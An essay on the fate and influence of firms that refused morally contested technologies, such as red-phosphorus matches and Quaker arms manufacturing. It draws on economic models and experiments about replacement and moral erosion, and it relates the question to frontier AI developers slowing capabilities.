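# What happened to ethically motivated firms that abstained from contested technologies

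## What counts as abstaining from a technology, and how can a firm's influence be judged?

Firms sometimes refuse on moral grounds to use a technology that is legal and profitable for their rivals. In 1891 the Salvation Army opened a match factory in east London that used harmless red phosphorus instead of the white phosphorus that rotted matchworkers' jaws. The matches cost more, shoppers went back to cheaper ones, and by 1901 the factory had closed for good, according to London Museum's catalog entry *Lid, matchbox lid*. Yet in 1908 Parliament passed an Act against white phosphorus matches, and Oxley-Brennan's *The Salvation Army match factory* reprints the notice warning shopkeepers not to sell any after 31 December 1910. Albright & Wilson, a chemical company founded by two Quakers, survived, but its refusal to make weapons did not last. Its pacifist chairman, William Arthur Albright,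 resigned in July 1915 because he would not help to make them. The next month the British government ordered 350,000 phosphorus grenades, and Albright's shares later passed to a colleague who had invented a grenade.

Frontier AI developers, which train some of the most capable models in existence, now face a choice of this kind. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes as slowing AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. A company that paused alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026). In the economic model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), restraint by one laboratory reduces risk 27% as much as the same restraint would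 as a common rule.

### Definitions and motives

Abstention is a firm's choice, on moral grounds, not to make, sell, buy or use a technology that it could profitably use. Technology includes processes as well as products, so a match manufacturer that refuses to dip its matches in white phosphorus is abstaining. A firm is not abstaining if it is obeying a ban, because it has no choice, or if it lacks the money or skill to use the technology, because it gives nothing up. A technology is contested when many people object to it on moral grounds and the law either permits it or has not settled the matter.

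Delay is abstention for a limited time or until a stated condition holds. Selective adoption means using a technology in some forms or for some purposes while refusing others. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026), a study of why organizations drop AI systems, mentions a case that resembles selective adoption, whatever the motive. HireVue, whose software screens job applicants, removed facial analysis from its algorithm and kept the rest.

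A pause can look like a lasting refusal until enough time has passed. Chappidi and Singh had to discard many apparent abandonments because the system had come back or had never gone away. Uber suspended its vehicles in Tempe, Arizona, but continued in Pittsburgh. Malta stopped a video surveillance program, then appointed a new board to oversee it years later.

Motive is harder to establish than duration. A firm with a moral motive thinks the technology is wrong and would refuse it even if nobody were watching. A reputational motive is fear of what customers, staff or newspapers will think. A fiduciary motive comes from the duty to look after other people's money, as when a pension fund sells tobacco shares because it expects lawsuits to sink them. Sometimes a firm abstains because the product would be unprofitable. In principle, one could ask whether the firm would still refuse if all its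 other reasons vanished, but firms rarely test this, and their public explanations are a poor guide.

Chappidi and Singh's findings show how much the apparent motive for abandoning an AI system depends on the source of the cases. Ethical concerns were among the contributing factors in 81 of the 91 abandoned systems they took from a public database of AI incidents. They also surveyed people who build and manage AI systems, who described 12 projects that their organizations had dropped and 5 that the respondents thought should have been dropped. Ethical concerns were a factor in 3 of these 17 projects, and technical difficulties in development were a factor in 14. The survey is tiny and the database collects scandals, so neither share is a good estimate of how often ethics is the deciding reason. I also would not read the gap as proof that firms stop for practical reasons and then claim ethical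 ones. In an opposite case that Chappidi and Singh describe, critics attacked Alpaca, a Stanford University language model, for spreading misinformation, and the university's spokesperson attributed its withdrawal to the cost of running it.

Cost is probably the best evidence of a moral motive. It is hard to explain by reputation or profit alone why a firm would keep refusing after the refusal has become expensive and public attention has moved elsewhere. Motive also matters for judging influence. If a firm drops a product because it expects lawsuits, rivals that later drop it may be responding to the same legal risk rather than to the firm's example.

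### Four questions

Four questions apply to every abstaining firm: what became of it, how far the technology spread, whether the industry's norm changed, and how much of that the refusal caused.

A firm's fate includes what happened to its scruples as well as whether it stayed solvent. Albright & Wilson stayed in business, but the people who objected to weapons had left its board. Spread means how many firms took up the technology and how much of it they used. An industry norm is what firms in a trade expect of one another, whether by custom, shared standard or law. It may start as a voluntary commitment, which is a public promise that no law enforces, and become more binding later.

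The fourth question is the hardest because the answer depends on what would have happened if the firm had not abstained. The order of events cannot settle that, as an invented example shows.

Suppose ten workshops make all of a country's varnish, 100 tins a year each, with a solvent that makes their workers ill. One owner stops using the solvent and sells a more expensive substitute, meaning a product that does the same job without the disputed feature. The other nine workshops then sell 80 more tins of the old varnish a year between them. This is called replacement, and the replacement rate is 80%, the share of the owner's abandoned output that rivals make up. Sales of the harmful varnish fall from 1,000 tins a year to 980. (If the owner had controlled a bottleneck, a position such as a key patent that others cannot easily get around, the fall might have been much larger.) Five years later,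 parliament bans the solvent.

Whether the owner changed the trade depends on when the ban would have come without the refusal. Perhaps hospital doctors had been counting sick varnish workers for years, and their figures persuaded first the owner and then parliament. In that case the ban would have come in the fifth year anyway, and the refusal prevented 100 tins, 20 a year for five years. Or perhaps ministers had believed the trade's claim that varnish without the solvent was impossible, until the owner produced it. If the ban would otherwise have come in the ninth year, the country would have used 9,000 tins without the refusal and used 4,900 with it, a saving of 4,100. The owner might also have been the only member of the trade association arguing for reform, and by leaving might have delayed a ban that was due in the fourth year. In that case the refusal added 900 tins.

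All three histories look the same in a short account, with a refusal followed by a ban. Telling them apart takes other evidence, such as whom the legislators listened to, whether they were already moving toward a ban before the refusal, and whether neighboring countries with no such owner passed the same law at about the same time. The real match trade is hard to judge for the same reason. English Heritage recounts that between the Salvation Army's factory and the Act of 1908, newspapers campaigned about phosphorus poisoning, the government prosecuted the big matchmaker Bryant & May in 1898, and that company's own chairman called for a ban in 1901.

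### Which refusals get remembered

Anyone collecting cases of abstention starts with the ones somebody wrote down. The refusals that make good stories are those of firms that were ahead of their time or ruined themselves for a principle. A company that turned something down at a board meeting, lost a little money and changed nobody's mind leaves at most a line in the minutes, which may not survive. Historians can follow the quarrel at Albright & Wilson because its papers are in a Birmingham archive, and the quantity of surviving papers was one reason for studying the firm.

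Counting only famous firms can greatly distort a tally of outcomes. Suppose 100 firms refuse a technology. Five become famous because their industry came round to their view, five become famous because they went under, and the other 90 are forgotten. A historian who studied only the famous ten would conclude that half of abstainers win the argument and half go bankrupt, when the figures among all 100 might be 5% each. Some of the forgotten firms may also have helped change a norm without getting credit, so the true success rate could be higher than 5% by an unknowable amount.

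Records of AI systems give some idea of how many abstentions go unrecorded. The database that Chappidi and Singh used held 2,109 entries, and fewer than 5% involved an abandoned system. Of the 91 cases they kept, 77 concerned systems already in use. A project that a manager with qualms stopped at the proposal stage has harmed nobody, so there is rarely an incident to report. Asking people directly helped only a little. They designed the survey to find dropped projects, but its 28 usable responses described 12 of these and 23 projects that went ahead and that respondents thought justified.

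Remembered cases cannot give a success rate, but they can show how a firm's refusal influenced, or failed to influence, the rest of its trade. A single well-documented case is useful for this.

### Two collections of restraint

Researchers worried about AI have already looked for technologies that people could have pursued but did not. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* investigated when ethical concerns, or risks to other people, can outweigh large concrete incentives. It defined a resisted temptation as a case where an actor might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not fall directly on that actor. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, and planned to answer a standard set of questions about each. This is a sensible way to begin, but it draws on what people happen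 to remember.

The resulting list, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, had three investigated cases as of its last edit in October 2023. It also had eleven that its editors thought plausible but had not investigated, including fracking, airships and the genetic engineering of humans.

| Investigated case | Who held back | Estimated value forgone | What held them back |
|---|---|---|---|
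| Geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate) | Global organizations, large countries | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Opposition from scientists and environmental groups to early experiments |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition that became national, political decisions, accidents |
| Vaccine challenge trials (infecting volunteers on purpose) | Drug companies, ethics review boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1,000,000 lives in the COVID-19 pandemic | Review boards with more to fear from approving a bad trial than from blocking a good one |

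Jeffrey Heninger did the case studies, and AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from them, many of them tentatively. Social norms can be a strong deterrent, especially when combined with enforced regulations. Scientists have unusual influence early on. For example, after the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold in two years. Keeping a technology out of use also slows its improvement. Companies that build few nuclear plants, for instance, do not learn to build them cheaply.

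AI Impacts' biggest doubt about its own cases is whether anyone was really tempted. Releasing vaccines two months earlier would have saved many lives, but it is unclear whether Pfizer or Moderna would have earned more. The same doubt applies to any claim that a firm abstained, because a refusal that required no sacrifice is weak evidence of how firms behave when they have a lot to lose.

Katja Grace of the same group had already made a shorter list of this kind in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). It covers valuable technologies that concern about safety or ethics had slowed, including medical research, nuclear energy, human cloning and genetic engineering, whose early practitioners organized a moratorium. She concluded that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people commonly think.

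Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, compiled the larger collection, which he described as a longlist of about 160 candidate cases, many still in need of further analysis. It covers restraint that one actor chose, that several coordinated or that outsiders imposed, and includes Maas's subjective ratings of how strong the restraint was and how well it transfers to advanced AI. Examples in the accompanying essay, *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), include Japan's 250-year restriction on firearms and the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that states considered or began, most of which they gave up. Maas argues that known cases of restraint probably understate the total, because technologies nobody built get little attention and people later assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked. In his view, the record of restraint is imperfect but better than rational self-interest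 would predict.

Some of the entries may have ordinary commercial explanations. The essay attributes the decline of early electric cars to the appeal of gasoline cars as more masculine and better for touring, but the batteries of the time were also very weak. Maas is cautious about applying past cases of unilateral restraint to AI. Those cases often involved long and uncertain development with nothing to sell along the way, control by a single institution, or public aversion, and these conditions seem weaker or absent in AI.

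Both collections are mostly about states, scientific fields and publics, so they offer limited evidence about a single company. A government can stop every utility in the country from building a reactor, and a scientific community can make a topic disreputable for all its members, but a firm that declines to build something has no such control over other firms. Drug companies appear in the AI Impacts table, but review boards constrained all of them alike, so the case does not show what happens to one company that holds back while its competitors go ahead.

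## If one firm refuses, how much does a technology's use fall?

In the hypothetical varnish trade, rivals replaced 80 of every 100 tins that the abstaining owner gave up. In a competitive market, that share depends on how readily buyers cut back when the price rises and how readily other sellers expand.

### How rivals fill the gap

Suppose people buy 10,000 units of a product a year, and a small supplier that makes 100 of them stops on moral grounds. Buyers still want 10,000 units at the old price, but sellers now offer only 9,900, so the price rises. Some buyers drop out and the remaining sellers make more, until the gap of 100 has closed.

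Economists measure both responses by elasticity, the percentage by which a quantity changes when the price changes by 1%. Let e_D be the size of the elasticity of demand and e_S the elasticity of rivals' supply. Each 1% rise in price closes a gap of e_D + e_S percent of the market, so closing a gap of 1% takes a rise of 1/(e_D + e_S) percent. Buyers respond by using e_D times that percentage less. For each unit that the firm withdraws, total use therefore falls by

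e_D/(e_D + e_S)

and rivals supply the remaining e_S/(e_D + e_S), which is the replacement rate.

With e_D = 0.5 and e_S = 2, the firm's withdrawal of 100 units raises the price by 0.4%. Buyers then use 0.2% less, which is 20 units, and rivals make 0.8% more, which is about 80 units, so the replacement rate is 80%.

Rivals cannot always expand so easily. If their factories are nearly full and e_S is only 0.1, the price has to rise by about 1.7% before the gap closes. Total use then falls by 83 units, and the replacement rate is 17%. If rivals can make nothing extra at any price, use falls by the whole 100. If they can make any amount at the old cost, the price stays the same and use does not fall. Supply usually becomes more elastic over time because rivals can build factories and train staff, so a refusal may reduce use by a lot in its first year but only a little after ten years.

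A big firm is harder to replace than a small one because its rivals have less existing output to expand. If a firm with market share m makes a small cut in its output, total use falls by e_D/(e_D + (1 − m)e_S) for each unit cut. With the first pair of elasticities and a share of 60%, total use falls by 38 units for every 100 the firm cuts, instead of 20. If the firm holds a bottleneck such as a key patent, e_S is close to zero until the patent expires.

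The firm can also reduce use further by offering its customers a substitute. Suppose 60 of the small supplier's 100 customers accept a version made without the disputed process. Those 60 no longer want the old product, so only the other 40 look for another seller. At a replacement rate of 80%, use among those 40 falls by 8 units, which brings the total reduction to 68 instead of 20. The Salvation Army's matches had this advantage only as long as shoppers would pay extra for them.

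When a firm stops buying 100 units, the price falls, sellers produce less and other buyers take some of what it left. Total use falls by e_S/(e_D + e_S) for each unit the firm stops buying, or 80 units in all with the first pair of elasticities. A buyer that abstains therefore has a large effect where other sellers easily replace a seller that abstains. In the market with nearly full factories, the buyer's refusal reduces use by only 17 units.

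These figures cover only the direct effect on sales, and they assume that rivals take the market price as given and have no scruples of their own. The formula does not account for changes in demand or bans that would follow if the refusal changed the minds of customers or legislators.

### Does competition wear down a firm's scruples?

The formula assumes that a firm has already refused. Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, argue that under fairly general conditions the number of rivals makes no difference to how ethically a firm behaves, which they call the irrelevance result. Many people suspect instead that no firm will refuse in a crowded market, because customers would leave it for a less scrupulous seller.

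In the model, a firm chooses a price and a level of moral effort, a, such as a cleaner process or a more honest label. Effort costs the firm c(a) per unit and brings society a benefit W(a), which the firm weights by α relative to profit. Buyers may also care about effort. Their dislike of it, in money terms, is φ(a), so they treat the product as if it cost its price plus φ(a). This dislike rises with effort when buyers want the firm to cut corners, as a patient seeking opioids might, and falls when they value good conduct, as buyers of fair-trade coffee do.

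Now let the firm raise its effort slightly and cut its price by just enough to leave buyers as satisfied as before. It sells the same number of units. On each one it pays c'(a) in extra cost and gives up φ'(a) in price, and it gains αW'(a) in moral terms. The firm keeps going until the two sides balance:

αW'(a) = c'(a) + φ'(a)

The number of units sold multiplies every term, so it cancels, and the number of rivals never appears. Competition makes customers quicker to leave a scrupulous firm, but it also lowers profit margins, so the firm loses less profit on each customer who leaves. Here the two effects offset each other exactly.

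Dewatripont and Tirole's result rests on three assumptions. The firm must care about consequences, counting the moral effect of its conduct in proportion to how much it sells. The cost of extra effort must grow in proportion to output. Prices must be flexible, so that the firm can compensate buyers for whatever they dislike. The result does not require rivals to fill the gap, and it holds whether a firm worries only about its own pollution or about the whole industry's.

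Prices are often inflexible, as when a regulator sets taxi fares or some doctors' fees. A firm that cannot offer a discount can compete for customers who like low standards only by lowering its standards. If all firms are alike and everyone buys from one of them, the condition becomes αW'(a) = c'(a) + φ'(a)ηL, where η is the elasticity of demand for a single firm's product and L is its profit margin as a share of the price. When firms set their own prices, L settles at 1/η, so ηL equals 1. If a regulator holds L at 0.5 while competition raises η from 2 to 6, ηL rises from 1 to 3, and buyers' dislike of moral effort counts three times as heavily. Where buyers prefer ethical firms, competition under fixed prices raises standards instead.

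A very ethical firm can have trouble even when prices are free to adjust. Suppose a cleaner process adds 3 pence to the cost of a tin, and buyers, who like the result less, will pay 2 pence less for it. The owner values the harm avoided at 6 pence a tin, a penny more than the 5 pence the change costs the firm. If the firm's margin was 20 pence, it still earns 15 pence a tin. If competition had already cut the margin to 4 pence, the firm loses a penny on every tin and cannot continue unless someone covers the loss.

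Dewatripont and Tirole find that, with buyers of this kind, intense competition pushes every firm toward the standards of the least ethical one, and a single profit-seeking entrant can have this effect in a market of non-profits. They cite research that found non-profit hospitals tied managers' pay and dismissal more closely to financial results when for-profit competitors were stronger. Competition does less to weaken ethical standards that come from workers and investors, because people who accept lower pay or returns to be part of an ethical firm reduce its costs.

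Abstention is an extreme level of moral effort, so abstaining firms are the most likely to run into the break-even problem. Many of them may not fit the first assumption either. A pacifist manufacturer, for example, may object as strongly to making a few weapons as to making many. As such a firm's potential sales grow, refusing means giving up more profit, but its moral objection stays the same. Competition can therefore raise or lower the profit the firm gives up. New entrants that divide the market into smaller shares reduce that profit, while antitrust enforcement that leads each firm to sell more increases it.

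### When buyers cannot tell firms apart

Dewatripont and Tirole's buyers can see what each firm does. Baland and Ferroni (2026), in *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, change only this part of the model. Their buyers know the average conduct of the industry but not that of any single firm, which seems realistic after a scandal such as Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, when one company's misconduct damaged the reputation of a whole sector. If there are n firms, a firm that improves its conduct raises the average by only 1/n of the improvement, so the condition becomes

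αW'(a) = c'(a) + φ'(a)/n

where buyers now judge φ' at the industry's average. When they value good conduct, each firm pays the full cost of its own effort and shares the reward with its competitors.

Baland and Ferroni use W = ln(1 + a) and c = a²/2. If α = 2 and φ' = −1, meaning buyers will pay 1 more for each extra unit of effort, the condition is 2/(1 + a) = a − 1/n. With one firm, this gives a² = 3, so a is about 1.73. With ten firms, it gives a² + 0.9a − 2.1 = 0, so a is about 1.07. The other values below come from the same equation, with the sign of φ' reversed in the last column.

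| Number of firms | Effort if buyers value it | Effort if buyers dislike it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.73 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| Very many | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In a market with very many firms, each firm's effort is 1.00, the level its own conscience supports. Buyers who care raise effort by 0.73 when there is one firm but by only 0.07 when there are ten. Buyers who want lower standards also lose influence as the number of firms grows, so competition improves conduct in the last column. If buyers could see each firm's conduct, effort would stay at 1.73 with buyers who care and 0.41 with buyers who want lower standards, however many firms there were.

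A firm that refuses a technology therefore needs to convince its customers that it has refused. Baland and Ferroni mention eco-labels and fair-trade labels as one remedy. Another is common ownership. If each firm owns large stakes in the others, it shares in the benefit when its good conduct improves the industry's reputation. A cartel does not help, because buyers still cannot tell its members apart.

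### Leaving or staying to argue

*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares two ways people can respond when they object to what a company does. They can exit, by selling their shares or boycotting the product, or use voice, by staying and trying to change the company through voting or pressing its managers. The terms come from the economist Albert Hirschman.

In the model, a firm is either clean or dirty. A dirty firm does damage h and can become clean by paying a fixed cost d, which is worthwhile for society when h is greater than d. Some people are socially responsible, meaning they give the effect of their decisions on others a weight λ between 0 and 1.

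Suppose the damage is $1.5 million, the cleanup costs $1 million, and a shareholder with a λ of 0.01 owns a millionth of the company. The cleanup would cost this shareholder $1, and its $500,000 net benefit to society counts as $5,000 after weighting, so the shareholder votes yes. A founder with the same λ and 60% of the shares would lose $600,000 and would vote no. A binding vote produces the best outcome for society if most investors hold small stakes in many companies and are even slightly responsible, but voice achieves nothing if most of them are purely selfish.

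When responsible investors sell shares in a dirty company, the price falls, and some managers clean up to restore it. But the lower price also attracts selfish investors, who buy part of what the others sold. *Exit vs. Voice*, a shorter account of the same work by Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, gives a result close to the replacement formula. If 10% of people divest or boycott, fewer than 10% of firms become clean. The paper cites a review that found that shunning publicly traded stocks had little or no lasting effect on their prices.

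Exit also requires people to want to take part. Unless the most responsible of them would pay most of the cleanup cost themselves, the only stable outcome is that nobody exits. At levels of λ close to those found in experiments, the predicted amount of exit is zero unless the pollution is extremely harmful. Exit can also make society worse off, because responsible people may push firms into a cleanup that costs more than the damage. Its advantage is that it can have some effect when the majority is selfish, provided that a minority cares a great deal. Even then, neither strategy generally achieves the best result.

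Broccardo and colleagues take people's values as given and acknowledge that this leaves out an important benefit of exit campaigns, their ability to change what people care about. This is a large omission for abstaining firms, since changing a norm may be the main thing a refusal can achieve.

The case for voice also applies less well to firms than to shareholders, because it depends on a binding vote and on voters who lose almost nothing personally. A match manufacturer arguing for reform in its trade association has no binding vote, and if the reform passes, it bears the full cost at its own factory. This puts it in the position of the founder rather than the small shareholder. William Arthur Albright, who resigned over weapons, gave up his voice as chairman, but the model is no guide to whether using it would have had any effect in wartime.

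### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

People who expect others to replace them often treat this as a reason to go ahead. In October 2016 Boris Johnson, then the British foreign secretary, opposed a motion to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia, saying that Britain "would be vacating a space that would rapidly be filled" by other Western countries. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) quotes him alongside Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped conceal Enron's losses. Fastow said that if he had refused, the company would have found another finance chief, but that this did not excuse him.

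The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) pointed out that the argument is very hard to refute for anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences. He distinguished it from a related excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter, which he attacked with a story. Hungry bandits raid a village, and each eats one villager's lunch. The next week they return with some moral qualms and find that every lunch consists of 100 beans. This time "each takes one bean from each plate" (reprinted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013). No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit leaves believing that he has done no harm, but the villagers are as hungry as they were the week before.

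According to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), Glover concluded that a tiny harm counts as a fraction of the whole and not as zero, a rule he called the Principle of Divisibility. For example, taking a hundred beans one at a time still takes someone's lunch. By the same reasoning, a small supplier whose refusal removes 20 units from a market of 10,000 makes a difference of 20 units, even if nobody can detect it.

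The principle does not settle cases where someone else fully replaces the person who abstains. If another bandit is ready to replace anyone who stays at home, the villagers lose every bean either way. Someone who thinks stealing food is wrong in itself still has a reason to stay at home, but someone who cares only about consequences needs a further reason, such as the example it sets.

Experimenters have tested how much the excuse changes what people do. In 2013, Armin Falk and Nora Szech asked people whether they would let a mouse die in return for money. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024) reports that 45.9% of people in that study were willing to kill a mouse for €10 when they decided alone, and 75.9% in a market.

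Other economists have disputed what this means. Falk and Szech saw prices fall as competition increased and took that as a further sign of moral erosion, but Matthias Sutter and colleagues showed that prices can fall without moral erosion. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir objected that people in the market had decided repeatedly and people on their own only once. When they had both groups repeat the task, the difference between the groups disappeared.

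Ziegler and colleagues checked this with a different harm, the cancellation of a €1.50 donation for measles vaccine. In the first round, 49% of people deciding alone and 62% of those in a market canceled a donation for €1.50 or less. Over four rounds, 59% and 89% did so at least once. So repetition makes people look more selfish, but in this experiment it did not account for the whole gap between the two groups.

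Whoever is right, that design is a poor test of the replacement excuse. Each trader could exchange only one unit, so in every pair of active traders at least one could reduce the total by refusing. Falk and colleagues tested the excuse more directly. They gave 124 people a choice between €10 and the life of one mouse, and put another 128 into groups of eight that were responsible for eight mice. Each member of a group could take €10, but if even one did, all eight mice died. Alone, 46.0% took the money. In the groups 58.6% did, and every group's mice died. (All the mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have been gassed, so the experiment saved some of them.)

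Falk and colleagues explain the difference by the chance that a person's own choice decides the outcome. If someone thinks that chance is 10%, refusing means giving up a certain €10 for a 10% chance of saving the mice, which makes sense only if they value the mice's lives at more than €100. As this predicts, people who thought their choice was less likely to matter took the money more often. But 17.9% of those who were sure their choice made no difference still refused.

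The pattern held when people chose between €10 for themselves and €15 for a charity that helps children with cancer. Among people deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% of people in groups, and no group's donation went through. When the groups repeated the task after learning the result, selfish choices rose by 12.5 percentage points, while people deciding alone hardly changed their choices. In a version where group members decided in turn, knowing what earlier members had done, only 2 of 30 donations went through.

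Ziegler and colleagues then used a market to test the excuse that someone else would make the trade anyway. Five buyers and five sellers traded, and each trade canceled a vaccine donation. When each person could trade one unit, they made 75.5% of the trades that purely selfish people would have made. When each could trade up to three, they made 78.3%. When anyone could supply or buy the whole market's quantity, so that no single person's refusal could stop a trade, they made 99%. The last trades each gave the buyer and seller 20 cents to share and canceled €1.50 of vaccine donations.

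Among participants whose earlier choices showed above-average concern for the donations, 72% still tried to make these last trades, so this result did not come from a few unscrupulous people doing most of the trading. When the researchers built markets only out of people with middling scruples, 99.8% of the possible trades went through. Traders partly created the replacement rate in this market themselves, since people with scruples went ahead because they expected others to.

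Researchers disagree about whether a social norm can stop people from excusing a selfish act on the grounds that someone else would do it anyway. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, a 2017 working paper by Bartling and Özdemir, reports that people did not use this excuse where a norm condemned the selfish act, and that they were more inclined to act selfishly where there was no norm and somebody else could step in. The published version (2023) says more cautiously that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse.

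A norm did exist in Ziegler and colleagues' markets. On average, participants rated canceling a donation for €1 as at best "somewhat socially inappropriate", and they rated it about the same whether or not others could replace them. Yet in the market where others could replace them, 83% of participants had already broken the norm by trying to make the least profitable trades. The two experiments' results can both be right if a norm needs to be strong to have an effect, or if ten people trading against the clock pay less attention to it, but neither experiment settles this.

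Mentioning the excuse that someone else might do it anyway may affect what people choose. Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, asked about 2,400 Germans to choose between cheaper products and ones with lower carbon emissions, such as an €85 flight and a €110 train ticket from Munich to Paris. Some of them read that if they did not take the flight, someone else might. This group chose the high-carbon option more often than those who had not read it, especially for travel and clothing, and expected more other people to choose it too. The results are preliminary, and the participants were consumers, not managers running a business.

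Expectations can also encourage restraint. Before one of the late trades, Ziegler and colleagues told some participants about an earlier session in which nobody had tried to make that trade, and told others about one in which most people had. Among those who could make the first offer, 44% of the first group tried to trade, compared with 70% of the second. An abstaining firm might lower the replacement rate in the same way if its rivals saw the refusal and expected others to follow. But these participants had heard about a whole group holding back, and one refusal among many willing sellers would give rivals much less reason to expect restraint.

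## What happened to Quaker manufacturers who would not make arms?

Quaker manufacturers belonged to a religious body that could ask every member to refuse to make arms and could expel those who made them. By contrast, a firm that refuses on its own gives its rivals little reason to expect anyone else to refuse.

The Quakers, formally the Religious Society of Friends, began to organize around the English preacher George Fox in about 1652. They had no clergy and believed that an "inner light" from God guided each person. *Quaker Capitalism* (Turnbull, 2014) describes a system in which monthly meetings ran local affairs, quarterly meetings covered a region, and a yearly meeting in London covered the whole country. Laws against religious dissenters kept Quakers out of public office and the universities, and many went into business instead. In 1850 they numbered about 15,000 in a population of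 27 million, but by then members had helped to found the banks that became Barclays and Lloyds.

Quakers opposed war from early in their history but were slow and uneven in applying that principle to trade. According to Karl Pearson's *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, Yorkshire meetings ejected Quakers for owning shares in merchant ships that carried a gun against privateers, while the Farmers and Galtons of Birmingham were supplying the government with large numbers of muskets. In 1790 the Yearly Meeting told local Friends to reason lovingly with anyone who made or sold weapons and, if that failed, to treat them as "those we cannot own", according to Central England Quakers' *From the Archives* (2018). Disownment ended a person's membership and any say in the Society's business, but it had no legal force, and a disowned Quaker could still come to worship.

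### Coalbrookdale and John Wilkinson

Abraham Darby, a Quaker, took over a disused blast furnace at Coalbrookdale in Shropshire in 1708 and learned to smelt iron there with coke instead of charcoal. According to a common story, his descendants lost their lead in the iron trade because their religion kept them from casting cannon. John Wilkinson, a neighboring ironmaster without such scruples, learned from boring cannon how to make accurate cylinders for steam engines.

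Wartime plunder helped finance Darby's ironworks. Darby ran short of money, and in 1713 he mortgaged half of the business for £1,700 to Thomas Goldney, a Quaker merchant in Bristol. *A Bristol-Coalbrookdale Connection* (Stembridge, 1986) traces the loan to Goldney's profits from a privateering voyage, on which private ships had a government license to capture enemy vessels. Goldney had invested £3,726 and received more than £6,800 as his share of the plunder, which included a Spanish treasure ship.

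For a while the Coalbrookdale works seems to have made no guns. Two that Goldney sold in Bristol in 1723 came from a Liverpool merchant, and the eight old cannon that reached Coalbrookdale in 1730 were probably scrap. But after Britain went to war with Spain in 1739, buyers wanted guns, and Stembridge describes a gun trade that grew under Goldney's son, Richard Ford and Abraham Darby II, all of them Quakers. She does not say how many guns there were or when the trade ended.

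The blogger Peter Shilston also writes that Darby II cast cannon after 1739, but gives no source. A reader asked him for one and cited Anthony Wallace's opposite view that the Darbys, as Quakers, would have nothing to do with the Office of Ordnance, which bought the government's guns. Both accounts could be true if the works sold guns to merchants and shipowners but not to the state. That would make the Darbys selective adopters, but nobody in the exchange produced a document showing this.

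Before Wilkinson's advance in 1774, founders cast cannon around a core, which left a hole down the middle. Anthony Bacon proposed on Wilkinson's behalf that they cast the gun solid and bore out the barrel. Solid-cast guns did better in tests, and the Ordnance Board made the method compulsory, according to *British Gunfounding after the Weald*. The ironmasters of the Weald, the old center of the trade in southeast England, would not pay for boring mills, and most dropped out. Wilkinson went on to bore cylinders for James Watt's steam engine, which leaked steam unless the piston fitted closely. He needed a different machine, since an engine cylinder is open at both ends and a cannon is not, but the skill probably carried over.

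Coalbrookdale fell behind in a trade it knew well, having made engine cylinders since 1722. If its managers had been supplying the Ordnance Board in 1774, they would have needed a boring mill for the guns, and what they learned might have improved their cylinders. But firms with gun contracts did not reliably become good engineers. So many guns from the Carron Company in Scotland burst that the authorities withdrew them from service. The war with the American colonists forced the Ordnance Board to buy from founders who had never cast a gun. *Concealed plugs and rotten trunnions* (Brown, 2001) describes years of bad castings and excuses from one of them, David Tanner of Tintern.

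Most of Coalbrookdale's troubles had nothing to do with guns. *18th-century ironfounding* (King, 2015) finds that competitors built a furnace just after Darby's patent on casting pots expired and cut into Coalbrookdale's Liverpool sales in the 1720s. Darby died at 39 without a will, when his eldest son was six. His grandson built the Iron Bridge at nearly double its estimated cost, ran up debts of £60,000, sold out and also died at 39. Canals and railways made the Severn, which had carried the valley's iron to Bristol, less important, and the industry moved to coalfields elsewhere. That shift hurt furnaces throughout the district, whether or not they had made guns. Smelting at Coalbrookdale ended in 1818.

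So the Darbys may have lost part of the market for engine cylinders because of their conscience, but only if they had stopped making guns by 1774 and had done so for religious reasons, neither of which is established. The company lasted much longer than its technical lead. It made 800 tons of iron plates for the steamship *Great Britain* and cast statues for Victorian towns, and the last of the Darbys died in 1926, according to the Public Statues and Sculpture Association's *Coalbrookdale Company*.

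Cannon founding spread despite Quaker refusals. By the 1790s the Ordnance Board was buying from Rotherham, from two Scottish firms and from Alexander Brodie at Calcutts, in the same county as the Darbys. The trade's main shared standard, which the Board imposed on its suppliers, covered how to make cannon and did not address whether to make them.

### Samuel Galton

By the 1790s the Galtons and their relations had been making guns in Birmingham for 70 years. In 1792 some Birmingham Quakers began to question accepting donations from the gun trade, and in 1795 their monthly meeting sent three members to talk to Samuel Galton and his son, also named Samuel. The father gave up the business within months and stopped taking income from it. The son (1753–1832), a member of the Lunar Society, a Birmingham club of scientists and manufacturers, kept both the business and the income.

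In January 1796 the younger Galton argued in his defense that his grandfather, uncle and father had all been in the trade and the Society had never objected. He had inherited the business, he said, and could not leave until he found somewhere else to invest his capital. According to Pearson's *The Ancestry of Francis Galton*, he also argued that a consistent Quaker would have to stop paying taxes to a government that prepared for war, and that a manufacturer was not responsible for how others abused his goods. He refused to promise that he would ever quit, and said that if he did, it would be from his own feelings and not under pressure.

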